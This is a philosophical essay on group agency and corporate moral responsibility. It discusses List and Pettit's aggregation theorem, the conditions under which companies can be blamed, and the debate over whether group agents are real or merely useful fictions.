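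The order of updating and averaging can change the result when people assign different probabilities to what they later learn. Suppose one person assigns a probability of 0.8 to a and 0.4 to "a and b", while another assigns 0.4 and 0.3. They then learn that a is true. If they update first, their probabilities for b are 0.5 and 0.75, which average 0.625. If they average first, the group's probability for b is 0.35 divided by 0.6, or about 0.583.

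Gordienko and colleagues call learning from the common ground "fair learning", because new information then benefits all members equally, and they blame the earlier impossibility results on its absence. But their model also replaces yes-or-no judgements with probabilities, so the result does not show that agreement on a common ground would be enough for a group that must accept or reject each proposition. The condition is reasonable for a panel of forecasters who share a model of the economy and are waiting for this month's figures. It would not help the hospital board, because its members disagree about whether they have a duty of care, which is the question the court would decide.

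## When a group's judgements count as moral commitments

A group needs more than consistent judgements to have moral commitments. Suppose a chemical company has resolved to choose whichever option earns the most, and finds that dumping its waste in a river earns more than treating it. The company would be consistent if it concluded that it should dump the waste. To have moral commitments, a group must also make judgements about what is right or valuable and be capable of acting on them, and other people must be able to hold it to them.

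### Values as propositions

List and Pettit's theorem applies to value judgements as long as members make them by accepting or rejecting claims, as the hospital board's members do when they vote on whether the board owes the contract workers a duty of care.

The theorem's implications for desires are less clear. List remarks that accepting a proposition could mean desiring it to be true. This reading leaves the mathematics unchanged, but there is less reason for desires to meet the theorem's conditions. A nurse can want to work on Christmas Day and also want to spend it at home. She can want to post a letter without wanting to either post it or burn it, although posting it logically entails posting or burning it. Intentions are more constrained, because she cannot sensibly intend both to work and to stay at home. This matters for groups because Pettit describes their desires as intentions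 that they either have or lack. A company can wish to be both the cheapest and the greenest in its industry, but it has to choose between them when it sets its budget.

People also value things to different degrees. One member of a hospital board may care far more about safety than about cost, another only slightly more. Pettit thinks that groups of the kind he describes cannot have degrees of belief or desire, so the board would have to express the comparison as a proposition, such as "safety matters more than cost". The theorem applies to that proposition as to any other.

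The board could average numerical weights instead, but when a judgement requires multiplication, as in the GDP forecast, the product of the averages can differ from the average of the members' products. Suppose three members give safety weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and rate a proposal's effect on safety at 2, 5 and 8 out of ten. Their weighted scores are 1.6, 2.5 and 1.6, which average 1.9. But the average weight multiplied by the average rating is 2.5. If a proposal needs a score of 2 to pass, this one passes if the board multiplies its average weight by its average rating, but fails if it averages its members' scores.

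### From judging to avowing

A group that has made a judgement about values could still treat it as a private working assumption. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit explains how announcing a judgement makes the group answerable for it. He distinguishes reporting an attitude from avowing it. Someone who concludes from their own past behaviour that they seem to favour lower taxes is reporting an attitude, much as they might report a neighbour's. But people who are asked whether taxes should fall normally avow an attitude, because they think about taxes rather than themselves and make up their minds in answering.

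Someone who avows an attitude, rather than only reporting it, gives up the excuse of later saying that they misread themselves. A group does the same when its spokesperson announces an intention. People give up this excuse because others are more willing to rely on words when going back on them would have serious consequences for the speaker.

The members of a company have the same reason to stand behind what its officers say. Nobody would lend to a company if unhappy shareholders could block repayment by claiming that the officers had misjudged the company's intentions.

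In 2003 Pettit used avowal to distinguish persons from other agents. A dog's beliefs and desires mostly fit together, but nobody can reasonably criticise the dog when they conflict. People accept responsibility for making their beliefs and desires fit together, and so do groups that collectivise reason. Pettit calls these groups institutional persons, though "of a bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

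All this makes a group answerable for acting as it said it would, and the chemical company could meet that standard by announcing that it puts profit first. Pettit adds that silence can also create commitments. Everyone knows that others expect them not to use violence or deception. People who do nothing to cancel this expectation are as responsible for violating it as if they had given their word, and he thinks the same is true of companies.

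This is a weak basis for moral demands, because a group could escape them by cancelling the expectation. A lender who openly threatens to beat anyone who defaults has cancelled the expectation of non-violence, but is no less to blame for the beatings. Avowal explains why outsiders can hold a group to the values it professes, but not why a group that professes no values should still respect other people's.

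### The conditions for responsibility

In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Pettit set out three conditions under which people can fairly hold an agent responsible for an action. *Group Agency* gives them in similar form:

- The agent faced a morally significant choice, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- The agent had the understanding and the evidence it needed to judge the options morally.
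- The agent had the control it needed to choose between them.

Pettit compares his three conditions for responsibility with the traditional Catholic conditions for serious sin, which are grave matter, full knowledge and full consent. His counterpart to full consent requires an agent to be able to do what it judges right because it judges it right.

One of his examples is a company that hides fatal design flaws in its cars, which is a morally significant choice. The company can make a moral judgement about it if someone can propose that hiding the flaws would be wrong and its procedures allow it to accept or reject that proposition. Its members can supply the evidence and arguments. The company has control if accepting the proposition would lead its managers to disclose the flaws. Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, finds that Volkswagen met all three conditions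 when it broke emissions laws, because it understood the harm to others and was free to comply.

Pettit argues that a company cannot escape blame by pleading that it is unable to make moral judgements. He says the plea refutes itself, because making it requires the concepts of right and wrong, and having those concepts brings the capacity to judge. But it is possible to have a concept without being able to apply it. Someone can know what it means for a wine to be corked and truthfully say that they cannot tell whether a particular wine is. Similarly, a company's lawyers may understand what "wrong" means even though its procedures never allow that word to affect a decision.

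The company could plead instead that it judged correctly but could not control its staff. Pettit accepts that this plea does not contradict itself, but thinks it is nearly always false, because a company that can run factories can also set up a system to supervise the people in them.

### Whether a group could have done otherwise

Some philosophers doubt that a company controls anything, because its members do everything it does. Ish Haji argued that groups would struggle to qualify as the ultimate originators of their actions. In a 2014 article on the free will of corporations, Kendy Hess likened these critics' picture of the corporation to a puppet. She replied that corporations act freely when they act from their own intentions and respond to reasons. This is a compatibilist view, which holds that an agent could be free even if earlier events determined everything it did.

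In *Do group agents have free will?*, List (2023) defends the stronger claim that groups can also have the ability to do otherwise. He thinks free will requires an agent to have intentions, to have more than one option that is really possible, and to act because of its intentions.

According to List, a company deciding whether to enter a new market has real alternatives if its goals, judgements and history so far rule out neither option. This could be true even if earlier events determined how every member would vote. Suppose two companies have the same policies and record, but one enters the market and the other stays out because a director slept badly. Each outcome could have been predicted from a complete description of the directors, but not from a description of the company as a whole, which would be the same in both cases.

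The company's intention is the cause of its action only if the company would not have acted without the intention, and would still have acted with it if circumstances had been slightly different. Suppose the directors vote nine to three to enter the market. If one of the nine had voted against, the company would still have formed the same intention and entered. Its action therefore depends more reliably on its intention than on exactly which directors voted to enter.

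One could object that this finds freedom in whatever the description leaves out, and that a director's bad night is a poor example of a company's free choice. List would answer that people are in the same position. He defends human free will in the same way, arguing that an option can be open to a person even if it is not open to the particles in their brain. His argument is therefore most useful against critics who accept free will in people but deny it in groups. Someone who thinks determinism would rule out free choice for people has no reason to accept it for companies.

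List thinks free will is not enough for moral responsibility. He thinks chimpanzees may have a basic form of free will, but nobody holds them morally responsible, because they cannot make moral judgements as people can. The main difference between a free group and a morally responsible one is therefore that the responsible group can judge its options morally.

### Responsibility that members do not share

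If a group meets the conditions, its members may meet them too, and blaming the group could be shorthand for blaming them. Pettit denies that this is always so. A case from Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, can illustrate the argument. Three judges must award damages if the defendant had a duty to take care, behaved negligently, and caused the damage by doing so:

| | Duty? | Negligence? | Causation? | Damages? |
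|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

The votes follow the same pattern as the workers' votes on the pay sacrifice, so under the premise-based procedure the panel awards damages that every judge thinks it should refuse. Suppose the award is unjust and ruins the defendant. Each judge can truthfully say they were against it. Pettit argues that blaming only individuals in such cases can leave a shortfall of responsibility, because each member may have an excuse that the group lacks. He adds that people could exploit this shortfall by forming a group to do what they would not get away with alone.

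The philosopher Frank Hindriks replied in 2009 that this argument takes too little account of how well members assessed the reasons for the decision. If the award was unjust, at least one of the three findings was false, and two judges voted for that finding. Suppose Judges 2 and 3 wrongly found that the defendant caused the damage. If they were careless, opposing the award does not excuse them, since they knew that the panel's findings would decide it. If they were careful and the evidence misled them, it is hard to see why the panel should be to blame, because it had no other evidence.

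This is a good answer for a small panel, but it is less convincing for a large organisation. Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a later prosecution for manslaughter failed. In such an organisation, each employee may reasonably rely on a colleague to make a check that nobody makes. Pettit agrees that managers often still deserve blame for designing the system, but some may have inherited it or not known how it worked in practice. Cases where knowledge is divided among employees therefore support the idea of undivided corporate responsibility better than cases where every member rejected the group's verdict.

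### Overruling everyone

Overruling all of a group's members seems harder to defend than overruling a majority. Nehring's three judges could avoid overruling every member by requiring a supermajority of more than two thirds for each finding, because at least one judge would then support any award the panel made.

This solution does not work for more complicated decisions. Take a constructed example, in which a committee funds a project if it meets at least two of four criteria:

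| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Member C | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | no | no | no | yes |

All three members would fund the project, but the committee finds that it meets only one criterion and has to reject it. Requiring unanimity for each criterion gives the same result. If one member's vote is enough to count a criterion as met, the committee finds that the project meets all four and funds it. But if A thinks another project meets only the first criterion, B thinks it meets only the second, and C thinks it meets none, the same rule would have the committee find two criteria met and fund a project that every member would reject.

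Nehring considers rules that settle each criterion separately, accept whatever all members accept on a criterion, and never let an extra vote for a criterion count against it. He proves that when a decision requires more than one, but not all, of four or more criteria, any such rule will sometimes overrule the members' unanimous view of the decision, unless it makes one member a dictator. Majority voting avoids the problem when the decision requires two out of three criteria. The problem also arises for any decision that depends on at least five criteria, if no single criterion is necessary or sufficient and meeting one more never counts against approval. Nehring suggests, from examples, that using probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgements would not greatly change these results.

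Nehring thinks that whether a group may overrule all its members depends on their relation to the decision. If they are deciding for their own benefit, their unanimous wishes should prevail. The workers themselves would bear the cost of the pay sacrifice, and it is hard to see who would gain from forcing it on them. If members instead share responsibility for a decision, as judges do, he thinks their agreement about the outcome has no such authority. The parties to a lawsuit are entitled to a decision that follows from the court's findings, and the judges' own interests are not at stake.

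This argument is persuasive about what the judges may demand for themselves, but their agreement that an award is unjust could still be evidence that the panel has made a mistake. Nehring observes that if the judges know one another's opinions, nobody can defend the award by saying the panel knows something the judges don't. Judges who all think an award unjust should at least review their findings before signing it.

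Many decisions fall between these two cases. In one of Nehring's examples, a journal's referees all recommend rejecting a paper, although most of them find it valid, most find it novel and most find it interesting. The referees are responsible to the author and to readers, which favours following the majority's finding on each criterion. But if those findings support a paper that no referee thinks worth publishing, an editor might reasonably suspect that the journal has chosen the wrong criteria.

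### Moral agency without consciousness

Most organisations acquire commitments without voting on them. List quotes Hess's description of people who go through the motions of their jobs and never see the corporate beliefs and desires their work creates. A hospital, for example, might pay surgeons for each operation, judge managers by the length of the waiting list and tell booking clerks to fill gaps with short procedures. Together, these rules would commit it to treating easy cases before urgent ones, although nobody chose this priority and it contradicts the hospital's published values.

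For Hess, the hospital's commitment is the one that guides its actions. For Pettit, the hospital has also avowed the opposite commitment, which is why patients can call it a hypocrite. In criticising the hospital, patients can use Hess's account to identify the policy it is following and Pettit's to hold it to the policy it announced.

Hess thinks that a corporation must recognise moral reasons and be able to act on them to be a moral agent, but that it need not be conscious. In 2017 she and Gunnar Björnsson argued that corporations can have the functional equivalents of guilt and indignation. A company can judge that it has wronged someone, and this judgement can lead it to apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures, as guilt might lead a person to do.

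Piovarchy reports an objection from Thompson that people who blame a wrongdoer want the wrongdoer to care, not merely to behave as if they did. Thompson thinks caring is an attitude towards a person, while a group can only have attitudes towards propositions. On this view, the hospital could accept that it harmed its patients, but it could not care about them. Piovarchy replies that people's anger at companies often subsides after an apology and repairs. He also argues that what victims want before they stop blaming someone does not determine whether they were right to start.

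In *Zombies Incorporated*, Leffler asks what people owe to corporations. Leffler argues that agents with a humanlike psychology are due an important kind of moral concern, and that corporations are not due this concern, so they are not agents of that kind. Leffler explains this by their lack of conscious experience. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, and Leffler thinks corporations similarly mimic agency without having the mental states it requires.

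The argument works against the few philosophers who have begun to give corporations the same moral status as people. It has less force against Hess, List and Pettit, who do not rely on corporations having experiences. They could accept that corporations are not agents like human beings and still say that corporations can understand moral reasons and act on them. To refute this, Leffler has to show that judging and intending require experience, which does not follow from people owing corporations less concern.

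Leffler and Pettit also disagree less in practice than the talk of zombies suggests. Leffler thinks there are instrumental reasons to hold corporations responsible anyway, partly as a bluff, because this may help them behave better and become more sophisticated. Pettit likewise thinks holding agents responsible is useful because it makes them more likely to do what others expect. In *Responsibility Incorporated* he added that treating a group as responsible can prompt its members to set up the procedures that make it responsible, much as parents treat children as responsible before they fully are. But Pettit thinks a corporation with the right procedures really deserves blame, whereas Leffler thinks only the benefits of blaming it justify doing so.

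List and Pettit conclude that the law should give group agents responsibilities, along with rights more limited than those of individuals. Briggs (2012), in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, accepts much of their case that groups are fit to have both, but objects to their account of why granting them is valuable. A group can be fit for responsibility even if giving it responsibility doesn't benefit others. A fine may push a company to improve its safety checks, but it may also cost the jobs of workers who had asked for better ones. If the benefits are the justification, whether the fine is worthwhile depends on its effects, which we cannot predict from a theory of group agency.

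### Groups built to do wrong

The conditions for responsibility have the awkward consequence of excusing some of the worst groups. Piovarchy imagines a company called ACME, whose founders designed its procedures so that it cannot count environmental harm as a reason against anything. Its constitution might declare such reasons inadmissible, or dissolve the company if it ever sacrificed profit for the environment. ACME destroys a rainforest, pollutes the groundwater and bribes officials to overlook it. Because ACME can neither weigh the harm nor choose to avoid it, it fails List and Pettit's second and third conditions, and they would have to excuse it. List and Pettit mention that such groups are possible but think they are unlikely in practice.

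Piovarchy agrees that ACME's founders may deserve blame, but thinks that blaming them instead of ACME misses why the villagers in the forest are angry. The villagers blame ACME for poisoning their water, not merely for how someone once wrote its constitution. The founders may also not have foreseen this particular harm.

Piovarchy concludes that responsibility depends on what an agent's actions express about its values, not on whether it could have done better. Philosophers call this an attributionist view. ACME knows its waste will harm the villagers but does not treat the harm as a reason to stop. A second imaginary company, Wonka, poisons a river without knowing its waste is toxic or having any reason to check. Neither company could have been expected to act differently, but only ACME's conduct shows contempt for the people downstream. On this view, blame is a protest against that contempt,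 and the villagers can protest even if they know ACME will never listen.

This explains the difference between the two companies well, but real companies are rarely as constrained as ACME. Shareholders can usually amend a company's constitution, so a company that refuses to consider the environment could usually have been different. List makes a similar point about Martin Luther's supposed declaration that he could do no other. He takes Luther to have meant that acting otherwise would betray everything he stood for, not that it was impossible. A company that says its charter gives it no choice is often in the same position, and people could then blame it under List and Pettit's conditions.

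ACME also shows how consistency can entrench bad values. Suppose the three directors of a similar company must decide whether to dump its waste in a river. The first thinks that the company should always choose the most profitable option, that dumping is that option, and that the company should therefore dump. The second accepts the principle but expects fines to make dumping unprofitable. The third agrees that dumping is the most profitable option but thinks that some things matter more than profit. If the directors vote only on dumping, they reject it two to one. But if they vote separately on the principle and on whether dumping is the most profitable option, they accept both and must dump to be consistent.

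A straw vote might not save the river, because the directors could resolve the conflict either by dumping or by giving up the principle. If the principle has been on record for years and the company follows its record, the directors will not vote on whether to keep it.

Consistency can even make a bad group more blameworthy. Piovarchy argues that a group whose decisions are too haphazard is less of an agent, and so less open to blame. A company that dumped its waste one month and treated it the next, for no identifiable reason, would show no settled attitude to the people downstream. ACME pollutes whenever it is profitable, which clearly shows how little the villagers matter to it.

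## Whether the commitments belong to the group or to its members

When the villagers accuse ACME of contempt, they treat the company as having an attitude of its own. But "ACME" could also be a convenient name for its founders, directors and staff. List and Pettit are realists about group agents, which means they think some groups really have judgements and intentions. Townsend asked how a group could become an agent. Other critics doubt that groups ever become agents.

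### The realist claim

In Pettit's starkest example, the workers' vote on a pay sacrifice, the group accepts the sacrifice under the premise-based procedure although each worker rejects it. Nobody could discover the group's judgement by asking the workers what they think of the sacrifice.

Pettit thinks the same is true of the group's intention. Once the workers have voted on the premises, the chair can announce that they will give up their pay rise. At that moment none of them intends to give it up. They later form intentions to do their part, because the group has decided, so the group's intention cannot consist of theirs.

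Pettit argues that a group which forms judgements, keeps them consistent and acts on them does what we expect of any thinking agent. He finds no good reason to say that the workers merely behave as if they had a common mind. In his view, a mind need not be made of something inherently mental, since brain cells are not inherently mental either. The workers are not like a puppet, which someone else controls, because their judgements come from their own votes and procedure. Those judgements also don't need evolution or training to give them a definite content, because they get it from the words the workers use to state them.

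This defence covers only groups that reach their judgements through their own procedures. If an owner dictates every decision a company makes, the company's views are the owner's.

### How the group still depends on its members

Pettit holds that a group's judgements supervene on facts about its members, and he rejects the idea of a group spirit independent of them. Supervenience means that the group's judgements cannot differ unless something about the members differs too, just as two screens cannot show different pictures if all their pixels are alike.

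Supervenience is compatible with a group's disagreeing with all its members. Compare the original workers with two constructed groups that use the same premise-based procedure:

| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Members who favour the sacrifice | Group's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original workers | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | accept |
| Two accept every premise, one rejects every premise | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | accept |
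| All deny the danger but accept the rest | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | reject |

The original workers and the workers who deny the danger all oppose the sacrifice, yet their groups reach opposite judgements about it. So members' views on the premises determine the group's judgement, rather than their views on the sacrifice itself. List and Pettit call this kind of supervenience holistic, because the group's judgement on one question can depend on what members think about other questions.

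The group's judgements also depend on its procedure. If the original workers voted directly on the sacrifice, they would reject it, even with the same opinions. Pettit therefore counts members' willingness to accept a procedure among the facts on which the group's judgements depend.

Two hospital boards that follow their record could have the same procedure and members with the same opinions about health cover, but different commitments, because the members' predecessors voted differently. The boards' commitments supervene on their members only if we also count what past members did, or what present members believe about the record. List and Pettit can accept this, since they say that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' "contributions". But a complete survey of the present members' opinions on health cover might then not reveal what a board is committed to.

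Supervenience does not show that group agents exist. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, objects that it states a dependence without explaining it, and that it presupposes the group agent whose existence is in question. The objection is fair, since a queue supervenes on the people standing in it but has no opinions. List and Pettit can use supervenience to answer the charge of mysticism, but their case for realism has to rest on the difference between the group's judgements and its members'.

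### Group belief as shorthand

In the mid-1970s, the philosopher Anthony Quinton held that ascribing a belief to a group is "always an indirect way" of ascribing it to the members. On his view, to say that the working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most workers are determined to resist it.

Pettit points out that, on this view, a group is no more a believer than any other collection of people who mostly agree. A workforce of 20 contains more than a million subsets of two or more people, and we could ascribe beliefs to each in the same way. Quinton could accept this, because he did not think that groups were believers in addition to their members. The pay sacrifice is a harder case for him. If "the workers have decided to give up their pay rise" means that most of them favour doing so, the sentence is false, even though the workers will act on the decision and others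 can hold them to it.

One could add conditions to Quinton's account. The philosopher Michael Bratman, for example, analyses a shared intention as a set of connected individual intentions, like those of the viewers who jointly run a television station. Pettit replies that people could meet such conditions and still agree to adopt whatever the majority favours at the time, even if the resulting views contradict one another. They would share intentions but lack the consistency Pettit expects of an agent.

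A better amendment would replace belief with something weaker. Worker A thinks the sacrifice is a mistake but may be prepared to treat it as settled. "The workers accept the sacrifice" could then mean that each worker is prepared to go along with it. Pettit would say that this willingness results from the group's decision and is not part of it. But before they voted, the workers were already willing to accept the outcome of the procedure, and that willingness, together with their votes on the premises, fixed the result. So the pay sacrifice example refutes the claim that a group believes what most of its members believe, but not the claim that every statement about a group can be translated into a longer one about its members.

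In a 2014 article, Pettit considered three ways in which group agents might be useful fictions. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, sets them out before defending all three:

- *Expressive fictions* are figures of speech, as Quinton thought. Pettit agrees that talk of what the bond market or the electorate wants is sometimes no more than this, but not talk of groups that organise themselves to form consistent judgements.
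- *Pragmatic fictions* give collective decisions more authority. Thomas Hobbes thought that a group could speak only through a representative, and that if the representative was an assembly, its majority spoke for everyone. Pettit replies that a majority can contradict itself, so it cannot always provide the single voice that Hobbes wanted.
- *Theoretical fictions* help to explain and predict behaviour. Scholars of international relations, for example, model states as agents with beliefs and desires. Pettit replies that if we can successfully interpret something as an agent, it is one.

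The last reply relies on a theory of mind that Pettit takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, so people who reject that theory have no reason to accept the reply. List has since taken the more cautious view that successful interpretation is merely good evidence that a group is an agent.

### Finding out what a group thinks

We usually learn what people intend by asking them, without knowing anything about their brains. In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (2017), Flanagan argues that we cannot learn a group's intentions this way because a group cannot speak for itself. When a spokesman announces a prime minister's plans, the information ultimately comes from the prime minister, who knows them first-hand. A court has no such first-hand knowledge, so someone has to apply a rule, such as majority voting, that turns the judges' votes into a decision. Flanagan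 concludes that we can identify a group's intention only if a rule derives it from the members' attitudes.

This lets Flanagan reverse List and Pettit's argument. He agrees with them that the intentions we ascribe to groups cannot all be rational and also all follow from members' attitudes by a rule. List and Pettit assume that these intentions are rational and infer that some do not follow by a rule. Flanagan thinks that they must follow by a rule, so he infers that some are not rational, meaning that they do not fit the group's own beliefs about the reasons for acting.

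The *Tidewater* case supports Flanagan. A majority of justices rejected each ground for upholding the law, and Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in his dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result", but people still say that the Court upheld the law. Flanagan does expect groups to meet a minimal standard of rationality. If majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, for example, we hesitate to say that the group intends any of the options.

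However, a group can follow a rule and avoid contradictions, as the workers do when they vote on the premises. Flanagan considers such a group merely consistent, because it does not reflect on a conflict before deciding what to give up. A group that takes a straw vote does reflect, and he regards the straw vote as a rule too. He replies that people do not generally have such a procedure in mind when they ascribe intentions to groups. His conclusion is therefore about how most groups work now. A group with a reliable way to review its conflicting votes could have intentions that were both rational and derived by a rule.

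His comparison of spokespersons is also doubtful. On Pettit's account, an official announcement can give a group its intention, so the spokesperson is not reporting something the group already knew. When a central bank announces that it will raise interest rates, traders know what it intends without knowing how anyone voted. They do need a rule to know that the announcement is official, but that rule connects the bank's intention to the announcement, not to the committee members' opinions about interest rates.

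Flanagan's question about evidence also divides people who believe in group agents. Many of them treat an organisation as a black box and ascribe to it whatever beliefs and desires make sense of its visible behaviour. Corver (2025) defends group agency in *Explaining collective agency* but rejects this approach. He argues that the main evidence for what an organisation thinks should be the beliefs and intentions of the members involved in its internal processes.

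Suppose a supermarket chain cuts the price of bread. An outside observer cannot tell whether the chain wants to help poorer customers or to drive a local bakery out of business, but the managers who set the price can. Looking inside the company would reveal the aim, but would not show that it belonged only to the managers.

An investigator still has to ask members the right questions. If she asked the three workers whether the pay sacrifice was a good idea, she would wrongly conclude that the group had rejected it. She would need to ask how they voted on each premise and which procedure they accept. She would learn even less from members' intentions at Hess's hospital, where nobody meant to put easy cases first. There she would learn more from the incentives and the order in which the hospital treats patients. Corver's advice therefore works better for decisions that a few people make deliberately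 than for policies that emerge from rules nobody considered together.

### Explaining decisions through members' aims

Moen accepts that a group's judgements can differ from its members', but he denies that we need a group mind to explain this. He relies on a principle of parsimony that List and Pettit also accept, that we should ascribe no more mental life to a system than we need to explain its behaviour. If the members' beliefs and aims explain everything a group does, we have no reason to ascribe beliefs and aims to the group as well.

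List and Pettit think groups have "a surprising degree of autonomy", partly because the same opinions can lead to different judgements under different procedures. Moen replies that members can change their votes to suit the procedure. His example has the same pattern of votes as the hospital board's. When the board votes on the premises, members 2 and 3 could each block the health cover by voting against the one premise that member accepts. If neither does, Moen infers that each cares more about the board's view of that premise than about the funding.

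Now suppose the board lets a direct vote on funding decide the matter. Members 2 and 3 can simply vote against it. But if they care most about the premises, they have a reason to vote for the funding, because the board can then accept both premises without contradicting itself. The results are:

| | Members 2 and 3 care most about the premises they accept | Members 2 and 3 care most about the funding |
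|---|---|---|
| Board votes on the premises | funds the cover | does not fund it |
| Board votes on the funding | funds the cover | does not fund it |

Moen concludes that what members care about, not the procedure, determines the outcome. Whoever sets the agenda has further control. In both cases, he sees individuals pursuing their own aims, whereas List and Pettit see a group reflecting on its judgements.

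But members' votes do not clearly show their aims, since people may vote honestly on principle or because they cannot predict how others will vote. Moen's analysis is even less likely to fit the workers. If they end up sacrificing pay, the analysis implies that they cared more about their group's official view of some premise than about their own pay.

Moen could reply that honesty and ignorance are also facts about individuals, and he allows that someone who sets an agenda may act on principle. This reply would preserve the claim that individuals explain the outcome, but List and Pettit already accept that what members do determines what the group does. They disagree with him about whether explaining the outcome in terms of individuals makes a group explanation unnecessary.

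List and Pettit compare a group's members to a person's neurons, which produce all of the person's behaviour even though we explain it by the person's beliefs and desires. Moen answers that neurons, unlike members, have no aims and do not vote strategically. This difference matters because people often explain a board meeting quite well by describing who wanted what, which nobody could do by describing neurons.

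When a large organisation outlasts its members, the group's commitments are more useful for explaining what it does. Suppose a hospital funds its workers' health cover for 30 years because it once accepted a duty to do so. An explanation that mentioned only individuals would have to track every change of staff and repeat that each new manager believed the hospital had accepted the duty. Moen could say that people often act on beliefs about fictions, as children do when they behave well for Father Christmas. But children's good behaviour does not make Father Christmas real, whereas managers who keep honouring the hospital's duty give its workers everything they could expect if the hospital really had one.

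Moen also thinks that treating groups as agents can mislead us. List and Pettit describe members as a group's "eyes and ears", but members may have reasons to hide what they know. In his example, three people all believe p, but two vote against it to stop the group from accepting q. The group then denies something every member believes, and Moen argues that we can understand why only by looking at the individuals.

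This limits the comparison with eyes and ears. Still, if a hospital board denied an obvious duty of care, an outsider might well guess that the board did not want to pay for what the duty required. That explanation would be roughly right, even though it mentions only the board's aims. The outsider would need to look at the members only to find out which of them had misreported their views.

Moen thinks it is often convenient to talk about groups as agents, and he does not want people to stop. In a related paper, he leaves open that we may be right to hold some groups responsible for what they do.

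### Whether an explanation through individuals makes groups unreal

Spiegel would replace group agents with a scientific account of how individuals coordinate, and takes one from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. According to Tomasello, human morality evolved in two steps. About two million years ago, early humans had to hunt together or starve, and they became able to pursue a shared goal while each played a different part. By contrast, he thinks chimpanzees who hunt monkeys together are each trying to catch the prey for themselves. Human partners came to expect certain things of whoever played a given part, and these expectations were the first shared standards. About 150,000 years ago, when groups had become too large for everyone to know everyone else, people began to follow common norms even with strangers from their own culture.

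Tomasello sometimes describes cooperating partners as a "we". Spiegel takes this as shorthand for what individuals have learned to do, and concludes that we can explain moral group behaviour without supposing that group agents exist.

Tomasello's account may well explain why people can build institutions, but it does not settle whether those institutions have commitments of their own, just as a history of how people learned to count would not settle whether numbers exist. Spiegel's proposal for making the account more precise faces the problem identified by List and Pettit's theorem. It treats a norm as a combination of individuals' intentions, and even if each person's intentions are consistent, the combination can be inconsistent. Spiegel suggests relaxing the theorem's conditions, but this would still leave a gap between the group's position and its members' views unless those views happened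 to fit together.

Spiegel's strongest objection is that a simpler description does not prove that what it describes exists. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas more simply than a list of what each particle is doing, but physicists can derive those laws from the statistics of the particles. Further research might explain group behaviour through the behaviour of individuals in the same way.

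The comparison helps realists at least as much. A gas's temperature depends entirely on its particles, yet physicists do not regard temperature as a fiction. If a hospital's commitments depended on its members in the same way, those commitments could be just as real. List and Pettit would have to give up only the claim that a group's attitudes are hard to derive from its members', which, as Spiegel notes, they present as a claim about what we can know.

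Critics also accuse realists of counting the same thoughts twice, once as the members' and again as the group's. Hess (2023), in *Re-bunking corporate agency*, rejects the charge and says that these critics ignore what kind of thing a corporate agent is. Pettit replies that a group cannot exist without its members but can form attitudes that they do not have. The workers as a group judge in favour of the pay sacrifice although no individual worker does, so that judgement is not counted twice. The charge is more plausible when a group and its members agree, since we may then learn nothing from the group's judgement that we could not learn from theirs.

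### Who answers for an institution's values

Suppose a hospital promised ten years ago to treat patients in order of medical need, and everyone who voted for the promise has since left. On Quinton's view, the hospital no longer holds this value if most of its present members reject it. On List and Pettit's view, the hospital holds it until its own procedures change it, so patients can complain to the present directors even though none of them made the promise.

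Someone who thinks group agents are fictions can reach nearly the same result by saying that new directors agree to honour earlier promises. The views differ when the hospital breaks its promise and no individual is at fault, perhaps because each department reasonably relied on another. A realist can still say the hospital wronged its patients, while a fictionalist has to say that nobody did, or that "the hospital wronged them" is a useful way to demand compensation.

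Spiegel thinks blaming groups is often unfair. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy collected data on about 87 million Facebook users without their consent, a US regulator fined Facebook around five billion dollars. Such a fine may hurt employees who lose their jobs or investors who knew nothing about the misconduct. Spiegel suggests deciding in advance who must take charge of each matter and punishing that person if they fail. List and Pettit defend penalizing groups because it gives members a reason to challenge their leaders.

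Which approach works better is an empirical question. Spiegel is right that the usefulness of blaming groups cannot prove that group agents exist, but nor are they disproved by the fact that individuals suffer when a group is punished. A fine imposed on a parent may leave the children with less, even though only the parent committed the offence.

In *From Trust to Corporate Agency*, Tallant and Pouryousefi give a different argument for realism, based on ordinary practice. Theories of trust generally hold that we can trust only moral agents, and people talk and act as if they trust corporations. But a patient who says she trusts a hospital may mean that she trusts its doctors, or that she relies on it as she would on a bridge.

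Under realism, members are still responsible for what they do on the group's behalf. Pettit holds that when an institution's aims conflict with a member's own, the member decides whether to act for the institution. A nurse who carries out a policy she thinks wrong is therefore responsible for that choice, even if the policy is the hospital's. Pettit also argues that members must think of the group's commitments as "ours" before they will act on them. A new director may read that the hospital accepted a duty of care and do nothing until she recognises that she and her colleagues now speak for the hospital.

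The dispute also affects what reformers should try to change, because replacing members changes the group's position only if it changes the votes that the procedure counts. Suppose the workers vote honestly on the premises, and someone who favours the pay sacrifice replaces worker B. The group still accepts the sacrifice. Suppose instead that worker A's replacement also opposes the sacrifice, but only because he thinks the danger is not serious. The members all oppose the sacrifice, as they did before, but the group now finds that there is no serious danger and rejects the sacrifice.

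Changing the procedure would also reverse the workers' decision if they still voted honestly. Moen's analysis predicts that the change would make no difference if members cared enough about the result to adapt their votes. An experiment could test this by assigning different procedures to groups with the same opinions and stakes. If Moen is right, a hospital that wanted to live up to its stated values would gain little from changing its voting procedure without also changing what its directors want.
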